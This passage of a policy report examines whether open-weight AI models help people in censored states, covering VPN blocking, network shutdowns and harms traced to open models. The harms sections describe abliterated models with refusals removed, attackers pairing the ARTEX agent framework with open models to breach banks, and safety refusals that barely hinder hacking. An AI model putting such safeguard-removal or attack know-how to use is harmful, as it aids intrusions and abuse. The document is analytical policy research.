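If the Beijing results carry over, giving people in restrictive states an AI model that answers political questions will not by itself lead many of them to ask any. They will use it for homework, code and entertainment. A developer claiming a political benefit from an open-weight release therefore can't count every download in a censored country, because the benefit comes from the few people who ask political questions and those who might in a crisis.

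Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", and a chatbot could still improve on a VPN by making that largely unnecessary. A student who doesn't know that the *Times* has a Chinese edition can type her question in Chinese and get an answer. However, the newsletters also told students where to look, and that changed nothing. If the main obstacle is that people don't think blocked information is worth having, a chatbot that gives political information only when asked won't remove it.

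A more promising possibility is that a chatbot will mention censored facts while answering ordinary questions. One of the Beijing quizzes included a question about how much of China's groundwater was polluted. A student who would never look that up might ask an AI model whether her well water is safe, and a politically open model could mention the pollution. Researchers could test this by giving some students a politically open model and others a censored one, then asking both groups months later about events that neither had been told to study.

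The gateway effect may be weaker for downloaded models. A VPN lets someone reach every blocked site, whatever she first wanted it for, while a model gives her only what its training allows. A programmer who downloads Qwen to write code gets a model that censors most questions about Chinese politics. If she installs a VPN to use ChatGPT or Claude instead, she can also reach Wikipedia and the *Times*. Like Instagram in 2014, hosted AI could be a popular service that gives apolitical people a reason to get past the firewall.

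Large numbers of apolitical users also help activists directly. When half of younger Russians use VPNs, a dissident who connects to one looks like someone who wants to watch YouTube. Similarly, downloading a popular open-weight model reveals little about a person, since most people want it for work. A model made specially for dissidents would attract more suspicion. Activists therefore have a reason to prefer widely used models, and developers have a reason to build political openness into them, where it is available to people who would never seek out a special version. Being one of many users protects activists only while they are connecting or downloading.

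Gateway effects can also lead to harm. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that when the United States banned alcohol, people who kept drinking may have met sellers of other illegal goods. They add that the Netherlands let coffee shops sell cannabis partly to keep cannabis users away from dealers in harder drugs. Similarly, an activist whose usual AI model refuses to help organise a protest may turn to an unfiltered one that will also write scam scripts. She probably has no use for them, but other people who arrive for equally innocent reasons might. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If it is common, a mainstream model that helps with lawful protest would serve activists and also give fewer people a reason to download an unfiltered one.

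## How do restrictive states respond to tools they cannot fully block?

Few restrictive states can block every VPN, but they can make VPNs slower, more expensive and riskier to use. When a government feels threatened enough, it may turn off the whole network, as Iran did twice in 2026. An AI model already on a laptop keeps working through a shutdown, which is its clearest advantage over a VPN. So far, restrictive states have put far more effort into fighting VPNs than into controlling what people run on their own computers. China encourages its companies to publish model weights.

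### How well does blocking work?

Russia started with a fairly mild law. Since November 2017, VPN providers have had to block the same sites for Russian users as Russian internet providers do, according to *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) by Meduza, an independent Russian news site in exile. If a VPN provider refuses, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, can have telecom operators block it. A second law, in force since November 2019, made every operator install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls.

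This equipment can recognise a VPN by its server's address or by its protocol, the rules that the connection follows. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and Russia, reports that the authorities have targeted the common protocols OpenVPN, IKEv2 and WireGuard. Developers responded with protocols such as VLESS, which makes a VPN connection look like an ordinary visit to an encrypted website. In July 2026 Kolomychenko wrote that Roskomnadzor had no way of dealing with VLESS and that its filters were reportedly near capacity.

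Roskomnadzor aims to block VPNs with 92% effectiveness by 2030. Kolomychenko considers this a vague goal that lets officials justify their spending whatever the result. If it means 92% of VPN services, reaching it might achieve little, because users could move to the remaining 8%. Roskomnadzor blocked 197 VPNs in late October 2024, according to Freedom House's *Another Door Closes*, but VPN use was still widespread in 2026.

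Russia's blocking of VPNs has become more aggressive since the summer. *Why VPNs in Russia now go down by whole hosting subnets* (2026), from the VPN trade site VPNLab, reports that Roskomnadzor now blocks ranges of 256 addresses at a time. A VPN company that loses one address can switch to the next, but not if it loses the whole range. VPNLab relies partly on an anonymous Telegram channel that gave no figures. However, Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that ten services faced tighter restrictions in one week in September. Antipov's *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (2026) describes an analysis of 1.3 million messages that also points to faster blocking.

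The faster blocking fits Kolomychenko's July forecast of a war of attrition that neither side would clearly win. The budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion rubles for filtering, about 20 billion a year, compared with the several billion a year that Kolomychenko reports for the earlier effort. But none of these reports shows how many people permanently lost access.

Even a temporary block can do lasting political damage if it stops people from voting, since restoring access after the election doesn't help them. In May 2024, Belarus's state telecom company blocked VPNs while the exiled opposition was electing its Coordination Council. People inside Belarus could reach the voting site only through a VPN, and Freedom House says the block affected the election.

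### Making VPNs harder to find and pay for

A state that can't recognise VPN traffic can still pressure the companies that distribute VPNs. In July 2024 Apple removed 25 VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request, and the total reportedly reached 98 by September. Apple had already removed VPN apps in China in 2017.

Since March 2024, Russia has also banned sharing guides to circumvention tools or even lists of those that work. According to CEPA, Roskomnadzor restricted 12,600 items promoting VPNs in the first four months of 2025, twice as many as in all of 2024. VPN advertisements still ran on Telegram and technology blogs.

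The newest measures target VPN servers and data use. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* reports that in summer 2026 Russia banned its hosting companies from serving VPNs. VPN users therefore have to connect through servers abroad, so all their traffic counts as foreign, even when they visit Russian sites. The Digital Development Ministry is considering a cap on foreign traffic. An earlier version of the plan would have charged mobile users 150 rubles for each gigabyte over 15 a month.

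Russian companies must also limit VPN users' access to their websites. Someone who reads a blocked newspaper through a VPN may have to turn it off to check her bank balance. She will probably manage, but every extra step leads some people to give up.

### Do penalties stop people?

Iran criminalised the use of "unauthorized" VPNs in February 2024, but the trade continued. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, a monthly review of Iranian posts about the internet (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), reports that an Iranian vice president said in August 2026 that the public did not know where 12 trillion tomans (about $54.5 million) in VPN revenue had gone. Some Iranians accuse the Revolutionary Guards and the bodies that filter the internet of profiting from VPN sales and watching the customers. The accusation is unproven, but buying a VPN with a bank card does reveal the user's identity to someone.

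Russia's approach is more ambiguous. Using a VPN is not a crime in itself, but since 2025 it has been an aggravating circumstance in some crimes. Another law, passed that July, introduced fines for searching for "extremist" material. CEPA says that the Kremlin rarely arrests anyone just for using a VPN and prefers to make people feel watched. A Russian may still read a banned newspaper but hesitate to send the link to a friend.

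This kind of fear could reduce political activity without reducing VPN use, so surveys and download counts would miss it. It would also affect people who run AI on their own machines, because a dissident who privately uses a model to help write a leaflet can still be punished for handing it out.

Democracies sometimes restrict VPNs too. TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) reports that authorities in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir banned VPNs for two months to curb "terrorist activities". Pakistan blocked only unregistered VPN apps.

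### Why don't states block everything?

Blocking also harms people and businesses that the state wants to keep online. Once a censor knows about a circumvention tool, the risk of this harm is the tool's main protection. Developers therefore try to make their tools' traffic hard to distinguish from traffic that the economy needs. VLESS traffic, for example, can look like visits to ordinary encrypted websites, which a censor can't block entirely without cutting off banks and shops.

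An earlier technique, domain fronting, relied on large cloud companies hosting many sites on the same servers. An app opened a connection that showed the censor the name of a popular site but kept the real destination in the encrypted part. The cloud company's server read the hidden name and passed the connection on. To stop this, a censor would have had to block the popular site as well.

Users lost domain fronting on the largest clouds because the companies stopped allowing it. In April 2018 Google changed its network so that fronting no longer worked, and said that it had never officially supported the technique. Amazon announced a similar restriction soon afterwards and warned Signal that it could lose its account. Signal, an encrypted messenger, had used fronting in several countries that censored it. Russia was blocking millions of Google and Amazon addresses that April to try to stop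 Telegram, though neither company said this was the reason.

Russia's attempt to block Telegram disrupted unrelated businesses while Telegram kept working, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020. By 2026 the government was better equipped and more willing to accept disruption, and it began slowing Telegram again.

Russian agencies and companies need VPNs too. The agencies reportedly spent at least $145 million on government-approved VPNs in 2024, partly to get around sanctions, and companies use them to reach foreign systems. The 2017 law therefore exempted the authorities and companies with a technical need. The government now plans to have the FSB, its security service, strictly oversee corporate networks.

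Such exemptions weaken the protection ordinary users get when blocking a tool would also hurt businesses. If the state can tell an approved company VPN from a student's, it can block the student's without doing itself much harm. Pakistan's registration of VPNs has the same effect. Activists are safest when they use a tool that businesses need and the state can't tell approved users from unapproved ones.

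### When do states turn off the network?

On 8 January 2026, during large protests, Iran cut its people off from the internet. Cloudflare (2026), which handles traffic for many websites, saw Iranian traffic stay near zero until 21 January, when a little returned for about a day. A stronger recovery began on 27 January. A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted 88 days. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) gives the same length. Iranians had little or no internet for about 107 of the first 146 days of the year.

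Iran had prepared for shutdowns by building a domestic network that could work without the rest of the world, and by giving favoured people "white SIM cards" exempt from filtering. Both stayed up during a shutdown in 2025. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by the outage-measurement project IODA, reports that both went down in January 2026. One monitoring group thought this meant the government had acted in a rush. It at least shows that in an emergency a state may cut off even the users and services it had planned to keep online.

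Russia has been shutting off mobile internet region by region since May 2025, officially because of the war. During these outages people can reach only an approved list of sites, including state banks, the government's service portal and loyal media. Access to these sites reduces the economic cost of an outage but can't remove it. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Opens Door to Widespread Digital Surveillance* cites estimates that one hour without mobile internet can cost a regional economy more than 750 million rubles, about $9.4 million. Some outages have lasted days or weeks.

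These cases suggest that the collateral damage from blocking restrains a government much better in normal times than during an uprising or a war, when dissidents most need to communicate. Satellite internet could change this, because Starlink terminals don't use the cables and operators that Iran controls. On 30 September 2026 an Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off electricity in a crisis instead. Digital Impact Lab thinks Hakami was mainly trying to discourage people from buying terminals, since a power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps. A power cut would also stop people from running AI models on their own devices once the batteries ran out.

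### What do states offer instead?

People complain less about losing a foreign service if they have a domestic one. Russia blocked or slowed WhatsApp and Telegram in 2025 and introduced Max, a messenger closely linked to state systems. Teachers, civil servants and students have come under pressure to install it, sometimes as a condition of keeping their job or their place at school.

Domestic services can also make surveillance easier. DW's *What you can do to bypass authoritarian surveillance* (2026) says many of them require a phone number, identity documents or even a live video of the user's face. During Iran's protests in 2022, the authorities identified protesters within hours after they created social media accounts. A dissident may get better service from Max than from a VPN that keeps failing, but she should assume the state knows who she is.

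Approved substitutes and blocking support each other. Once banks, schools and friends all use approved services, the government loses less by cutting off everything else. In an extreme case, a new firewall in Myanmar blocked many VPNs in May 2024 and in effect limited people to 1,500 websites.

### What have these states done about AI?

China blocks ChatGPT and has blocked Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, since 2023. It also requires companies to register AI services that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds that these rules involve identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. The rules apply to companies that serve the public, so they don't cover someone who runs a model at home for her own use.

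Russia considered much tougher rules than it adopted. www1.ru's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) describes a March draft that would have banned cross-border AI and required AI systems to pass inspection, including by the FSB, before the public sector could use them. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm Denuo, reports that parliament dropped both provisions in July.

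Russia's final AI law creates two privileged categories of model. A "sovereign" model has to come entirely from Russian developers, while a "national" model may build on foreign open-source models such as Qwen or DeepSeek. The state will check both for compliance with "traditional Russian moral values". According to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), the government can decide where only these models may be used. Interfax (2026) gives government information systems as an example of a sensitive area where this could apply.

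Almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), so a strict ban on foreign weights would cripple the country's own industry. Here again, the collateral cost of a ban protects a Russian who downloads Qwen, as long as the state can't easily tell her download from a company's. She will lose much of that protection if Russian developers stop needing foreign models or the government licenses companies to download them.

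Iran's controls on AI come mainly from its controls on the internet. An Iranian who uses an unauthorised VPN to reach ChatGPT or download a model breaks a 2024 law. In September 2026 lawmakers received another bill to tighten online censorship, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. Critics said it resembled an earlier bill abandoned after a public row.

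Neither the Chinese rules nor the Russian law punishes a person simply for having a model on her computer, and Iran appears to have no such offence either. Prosecutors may not need one, since they can charge the author of a leaflet the state considers extremist whether or not Qwen helped her write it. A government could also make AI use an aggravating circumstance, as Russia did with VPNs.

### Can anyone stop a download?

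Gladstein's claim that nobody can stop people downloading an open-weight model is mostly true of a determined person with time and money. She can use a VPN, find an unofficial copy of the site, or get the model from a friend. Because a model is a file, anyone who has it can copy it to memory sticks for people they trust, bypassing internet filters.

The claim is wrong about most people, because data limits and charges make large models hard to download. Downloading a compressed version of Qwen 3.8 27B, at about 14 gigabytes, would have used almost all of the 15 gigabytes of foreign data in Russia's proposed mobile allowance. The uncompressed version, at about 54 gigabytes, would have cost an extra 5,850 rubles. One user recalled turning on a VPN for a minute at a time during the worst of Iran's shutdown to save a 5-gigabyte allowance, which was too small for either version, and sometimes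 going four or five days offline to afford another.

Blocking also changes which models people get. A student in China can easily download Qwen, with its political censorship, from a Chinese site. To get a version with the censorship removed, she has to know it exists and get past the firewall or find a copy. Most students in the Beijing VPN experiment had little interest in foreign news even when access was free, so few people are likely to make this effort for a politically uncensored model.

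The timing of the download matters most. The table compares what the main state measures do to each kind of tool.

| State measure | VPN or Tor | Hosted chatbot | Model already on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Works until the censor recognises it | Needs a VPN | No effect |
| Cap on foreign data | Becomes expensive | Small effect, since text uses little data | No effect |
| Network shutdown | Stops | Stops | Keeps working |
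| Search of the device | May reveal the app | May reveal the account and past chats | May reveal the model and any saved chats |

A dissident who expects a shutdown should therefore download a model early, while millions of other people are downloading models for work. During the shutdown, she can use it to translate documents, write software and answer medical questions. She still needs a connection to find out what happened in the next city that morning or to send her account of it abroad.

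The main weakness of a local model is that police can find it if they search the computer. Having an ordinary Qwen model on the disk is as unremarkable as downloading one, but police might take more interest in an unfiltered version or one advertised as free of Party censorship.

### Why does China encourage open weights?

Chinese companies publish some of the world's strongest open-weight models, with their government's approval. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source". The day before, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3. Within a day, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

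Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads Xi's speech as a sign that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster cites Xi's call for "security and controllability" and his closing warning about losing control of AI. This reading fits the speech better than that of some observers, who took one line of it as a firm commitment to open weights.

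China has strong economic reasons to keep its models open. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites DeepSeek's founder, who told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also attracts users in developing countries, who may accept Chinese technical standards along with the models.

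Open weights also offer security. A company that hosts a model for a ministry can cut off the service, but with the weights, the government and the military can run the model offline on classified data. Chinese officials therefore value open weights for the same reason as Gladstein's dissident, who wants a model that no company can turn off or use to read his conversations.

#### Does Beijing fear what dissidents will do with them?

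Webster doubts that dissidents will cause a clampdown. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and watch what users post. The models come with political censorship, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Officials can therefore be fairly confident that AI will not help someone organise a revolt unnoticed.

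If the Chinese government, which takes great care over political threats, thinks it can safely let companies publish weights, then open weights probably give organised opposition inside China little help for now. The evidence that it thinks so is indirect. Webster bases the argument on conversations with experts and on the government's inaction, but officials might tolerate a real political risk because the economic gains are so large.

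The hardware argument also applies only to the strongest models. A dissident doesn't need a model as strong as Kimi K3 to write a leaflet, and smaller models with most of their censorship removed already run on laptops. The surveillance argument is stronger, because even a good leaflet still has to reach readers.

Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon is more likely to change Beijing's mind. Leading Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months, so officials may also expect dangers to appear in America first, giving them time to react.

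#### What limits is China planning?

Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter rules for more capable models. In one version, presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, developers would only have to register basic open models. Advanced ones would face a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive would normally stay unpublished. Cheung and Wang report that by late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining this approach to the public.

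Uren (2026) wrote in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. By then, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

A draft followed on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. It does not cover access to a model through a website or app.

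The exemption protects the Qwen and DeepSeek models that people have already downloaded, which China couldn't recall anyway. It gives future models less protection, because a developer whose model falls under the controls may need a licence before publishing the weights, and the government could refuse. Dissidents and criminals would both keep today's models but might not get better Chinese ones.

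### Do open weights also help the police?

A security service can download a model as easily as a dissident can. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users wanted help with the code and sales material for a surveillance program meant to search social media for posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the program's reports went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI could not verify this. The program appeared to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, so although OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts, nobody could revoke the developers' access to the model that ran the program.

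Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an earlier Llama model for intelligence work. These cases show that people connected to the Chinese state, or hoping to sell to it, build on open weights, but not that police have used such a system to catch dissidents.

The extra harm from open weights is probably small in China, which has strong models of its own and already identifies people in simpler ways that don't need a language model. During the 2022 protests against COVID restrictions, according to DW, the authorities found critics through registered SIM cards, device identifiers and real-name accounts. Open weights may matter more to a poorer government that could not train a good model or would not trust a foreign company with its files.

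Surveillance systems also make mistakes, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering will not eliminate them. A program that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging many harmless people will miss some real opponents.

The problem of false alarms is worst when opponents are rare. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 organise protests. A program that detects 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be an organiser. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 1,000 but find only 300 organisers.

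Anastasopoulos and Lian think that governments respond by swinging between harsh and lenient settings. They cite China's sudden relaxation of COVID controls in December 2022, after protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text to censor. The example fits only loosely, since the protesters opposed lockdowns rather than errors in a prediction program.

False alarms also constrain a government less if it doesn't mind harassing innocent people. It could use a cheap language model to read the posts of all 100,000 people flagged and send only the most suspicious cases to an officer. The government would still face a trade-off between false alarms and missed opponents, but a small police force could watch many more people.

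## What harm has been traced to open and unfiltered models?

Offenders use open image models to make child sexual abuse imagery, and hackers have used open-weight language models to break into financial institutions. The open models probably increased the harm in both cases. There is much less evidence that unfiltered language models have caused serious harm, and their use to make biological weapons is still a forecast.

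### Why is the harm so hard to count?

A model running on a criminal's own computer sends no record to its developer, and his victims rarely learn whether he used a model, or which one. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one attack in which the company could prove that AI played a part, because the attackers left their development framework on a device it could examine. In many attacks AI leaves no trace in the data that defenders collect, so Sophos thinks the true number of attacks involving AI is higher than any security company can show. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but its reasoning is sound.

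The known cases are also skewed towards hosted models, because the companies that run them can see what users do. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Finding more crimes committed with Claude than with Qwen, an open model, would therefore not show that Claude is more dangerous.

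The supply of unfiltered models is easier to measure than the harm they cause. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. The site already hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, as Özcan and colleagues report, so abliterated models are probably no more than 3% of the total.

Counts of listings and downloads don't measure how many people use unfiltered models. Several listings may be versions of the same model. Download counts leave out copies that people pass to each other and models whose owners remove the refusals themselves, which software can now do within minutes.

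### What would the offender have done otherwise?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models or older tools. Even a perfect count of crimes committed with open models would not measure this, because some of those crimes might have happened anyway. Under their framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat and the people who might carry it out, then works out how much harm those people could do without open models and how well existing defences would stop them. The analyst then presents evidence that an open model adds to this harm, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research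 was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models.

Suppose criminals run 1,000 scams a month, and after a new model is released they use it in 300 of them. If the monthly total rises to 1,050 and nothing else has changed, the marginal risk is the 50 added scams, not the 300 that used the model. If the total stays at 1,000, the model may have saved the criminals work without creating new victims, though it could still have increased the harm by making each scam more profitable.

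The framework can understate risk that builds up over successive releases. Each new model may add little to what the previous open model allowed, so each release looks harmless even though ten of them together add a great deal. A developer can avoid this mistake by also comparing the new model with a world that has no open models of similar ability.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, told NPR that AI is an information system akin to a search engine. The comparison works well for questions whose answers are already online, where a model adds little risk because criminals already have search engines. But it works badly when a model produces a new picture of a particular child or carries out an attack instead of describing it.

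The table sorts the main harms by whether they have happened and whether they require a model without safeguards.

| Harm | Has it happened? | Does it require a model without safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse imagery | Yes, with thousands of known items a year | Yes, though some hosted services have weak safeguards |
| Hacking | Yes, and it rose in autumn 2026 | No, ordinary open-weight models rarely refuse |
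| Fraud | Yes, but only anecdotes link it to unfiltered models | Usually not |
| Extremist violence | One claim of planning with an unfiltered model | Not always |
| Biological weapons | Forecast | Probably, for detailed help |

### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. In 2025, its analysts judged 8,029 AI-made images and videos to be realistic depictions of such abuse (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026). *‘Infinite violations’* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that this was 14% more than in 2024.

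The overall rise was small, but there was a large shift from images to videos. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 3,443 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Subtracting the videos from each year's total leaves roughly 7,000 images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, a fall of about a third. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Some showed children under two, according to IWF (2026).

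The IWF acknowledges that these numbers depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. They also depend on whether analysts can recognise AI-made material. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explains that analysts label an item as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim says it is AI, or its creator left information about how AI was used. As models improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, so the count probably misses a growing share of AI-made material.

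AI still accounts for a small part of the abuse imagery online. The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts it at 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025. The rest would exist without AI, including much of what circulates on Tor. But the IWF put 65% of the AI-made videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

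#### How much of it comes from open models?

The IWF calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material, but gives no percentage. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn each other against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company running the model could keep records that identify them. Some forums ban users for trying to use hosted models. People on these forums care more than most about anonymity, so they may not be typical. The IWF has also found subscription sites that generate abuse images to order, and chatbot services that people reached through advertisements on mainstream social media.

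The timing of the jump in videos is better evidence. Several companies released open video models in 2025, and IWF analysts report that offenders began using them immediately. The foundation says only that these releases may have contributed to the rise. That caution is reasonable, because its analysts may also have looked in different places. But offenders who avoid hosted services probably could not have made such videos without open models.

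Child sexual abuse imagery is the strongest case against open models when judged by marginal risk, the risk they add to what was already possible. Skilled offenders could already alter photographs by hand, but according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), people without technical skill can now use an ordinary computer to adapt an image model to depict a particular child. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum, some of which imitated identified victims of abuse. Nobody can recall these models, and much of the trade takes place on private devices and encrypted networks that the IWF can't see.

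The IWF knows of no evidence that artificial images reduce harm by replacing real ones, as some people argue they could. It describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders share free models trained on those photographs. She would be the victim of each new image even if every user of these models stopped looking at other material.

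Offenders use image and video models that they adapt for abuse, so the safety refusals of language models have little to do with this problem. The 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face are therefore a poor guide to it. Developers of image models can do more before release to prevent this abuse than chatbot developers can.

### Faked images of people the offender knows

Children also report faked sexual images to the IWF's Report Remove service, which helps people under 18 in Britain get sexual images of themselves taken down. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the service had received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The real number of victims must be higher, because a child has to discover the image and know about the service before reporting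 it.

The offenders are often children too. In South Korea in 2024, people used Telegram to spread thousands of faked sexual images linked to the military and more than 200 schools and universities. According to the IWF, 92% of the victims were in their teens or twenties, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and 11 boys had helped make or share the images.

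The Spanish images came from "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Teenagers who use these apps don't install a model themselves, and may not know whether the app runs on an open one. The marginal risk of open models therefore depends on how much they help the people who build the apps. Free weights probably make the apps cheaper to build, but a company could also train its own model or pay for someone else's. None of the counts distinguishes apps built on open models from apps built in these other ways.

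The harm also depends heavily on convenience. Most of the boys in such cases probably wouldn't have set up a model on their own computers, so removing the apps could prevent many of these fakes even if the weights stay public. Removing them would do little about the dark web forums, whose members already run their own models.

### Hacking

Hackers began using AI agents on a much larger scale in September 2026, according to *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) reports that some of them knocked services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

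The best-known tool is ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 for testing a network's security by attacking it. ARTEX directs agents that run on whichever language model the operator connects, and they carry out the attack with little human help. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, writes that the recent attackers paired ARTEX with mid-tier open-weight models.

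Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike could identify ARTEX because it recovered files from the attackers' servers. In October Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had also used ARTEX, and Martin reports that it was also behind a breach at the European Commission.

#### How much did the open models add?

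The NCSC attributes the attackers' low costs to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to other companies' hosted models without permission. The agency doesn't estimate how many attackers use each. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a third source, models that criminals take over after companies leave them exposed to the internet. Some of these may be open-weight models that companies run for themselves.

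Attackers without open models could therefore have used stolen or resold access, at least for a while. Hosted models help criminals too. According to Mishcon de Reya's account of its reports, Anthropic found signs that Claude had enabled attackers with little skill to work at the level of much more capable ones. A company can close an attacker's account once it notices the attack, but Vehent argues that this defence fails when attackers run open-weight models on their own machines. Avoiding account closure seems to be the main advantage that open weights give attackers.

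Open-weight models also make hacking cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares costs on hacking tasks that two models could both solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. That difference matters a lot to an attacker who tries thousands of targets and expects most attempts to fail.

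The NCSC says that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that the agents use tools attackers already had. It thinks that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, this counts in favour of open models because defenders can adapt. However, in minutes an agent can find a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years, and many organisations will not fix their weaknesses in time.

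It is also unclear how much the total number of attacks has risen. Three weeks before the NCSC's post, its chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that AI was helping companies find far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers have so far used AI mainly against old weaknesses and some AI-assisted attacks replaced attacks people would have carried out by hand.

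The NCSC had predicted roughly this in an earlier forecast, which said that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

#### Do hackers need an unfiltered model?

AISI tested open-weight models as their developers released them, and refusals barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but not persistently enough to stop the testers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a separate evaluation, which also found GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, far behind the best closed models on safety.

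A website that removed every abliterated model would therefore do little to stop these attacks. Stronger refusals would not help much either, because many hacking requests look the same as a security researcher's, and an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time. If a closed model can find a new kind of flaw, software companies can use it to fix their products before an open model with the same ability is available to everyone.

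AISI measured the gap by finding the closed model that performed about as well as each open one, then comparing their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. It also tested the models on simulated networks, including one where the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. AISI thinks this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

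| Test | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap outside hacking, averaging four months since January 2026. Uren describes an independent evaluation in which another Chinese model, Kimi 2.5, did well on structured security tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. This fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged further on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests.

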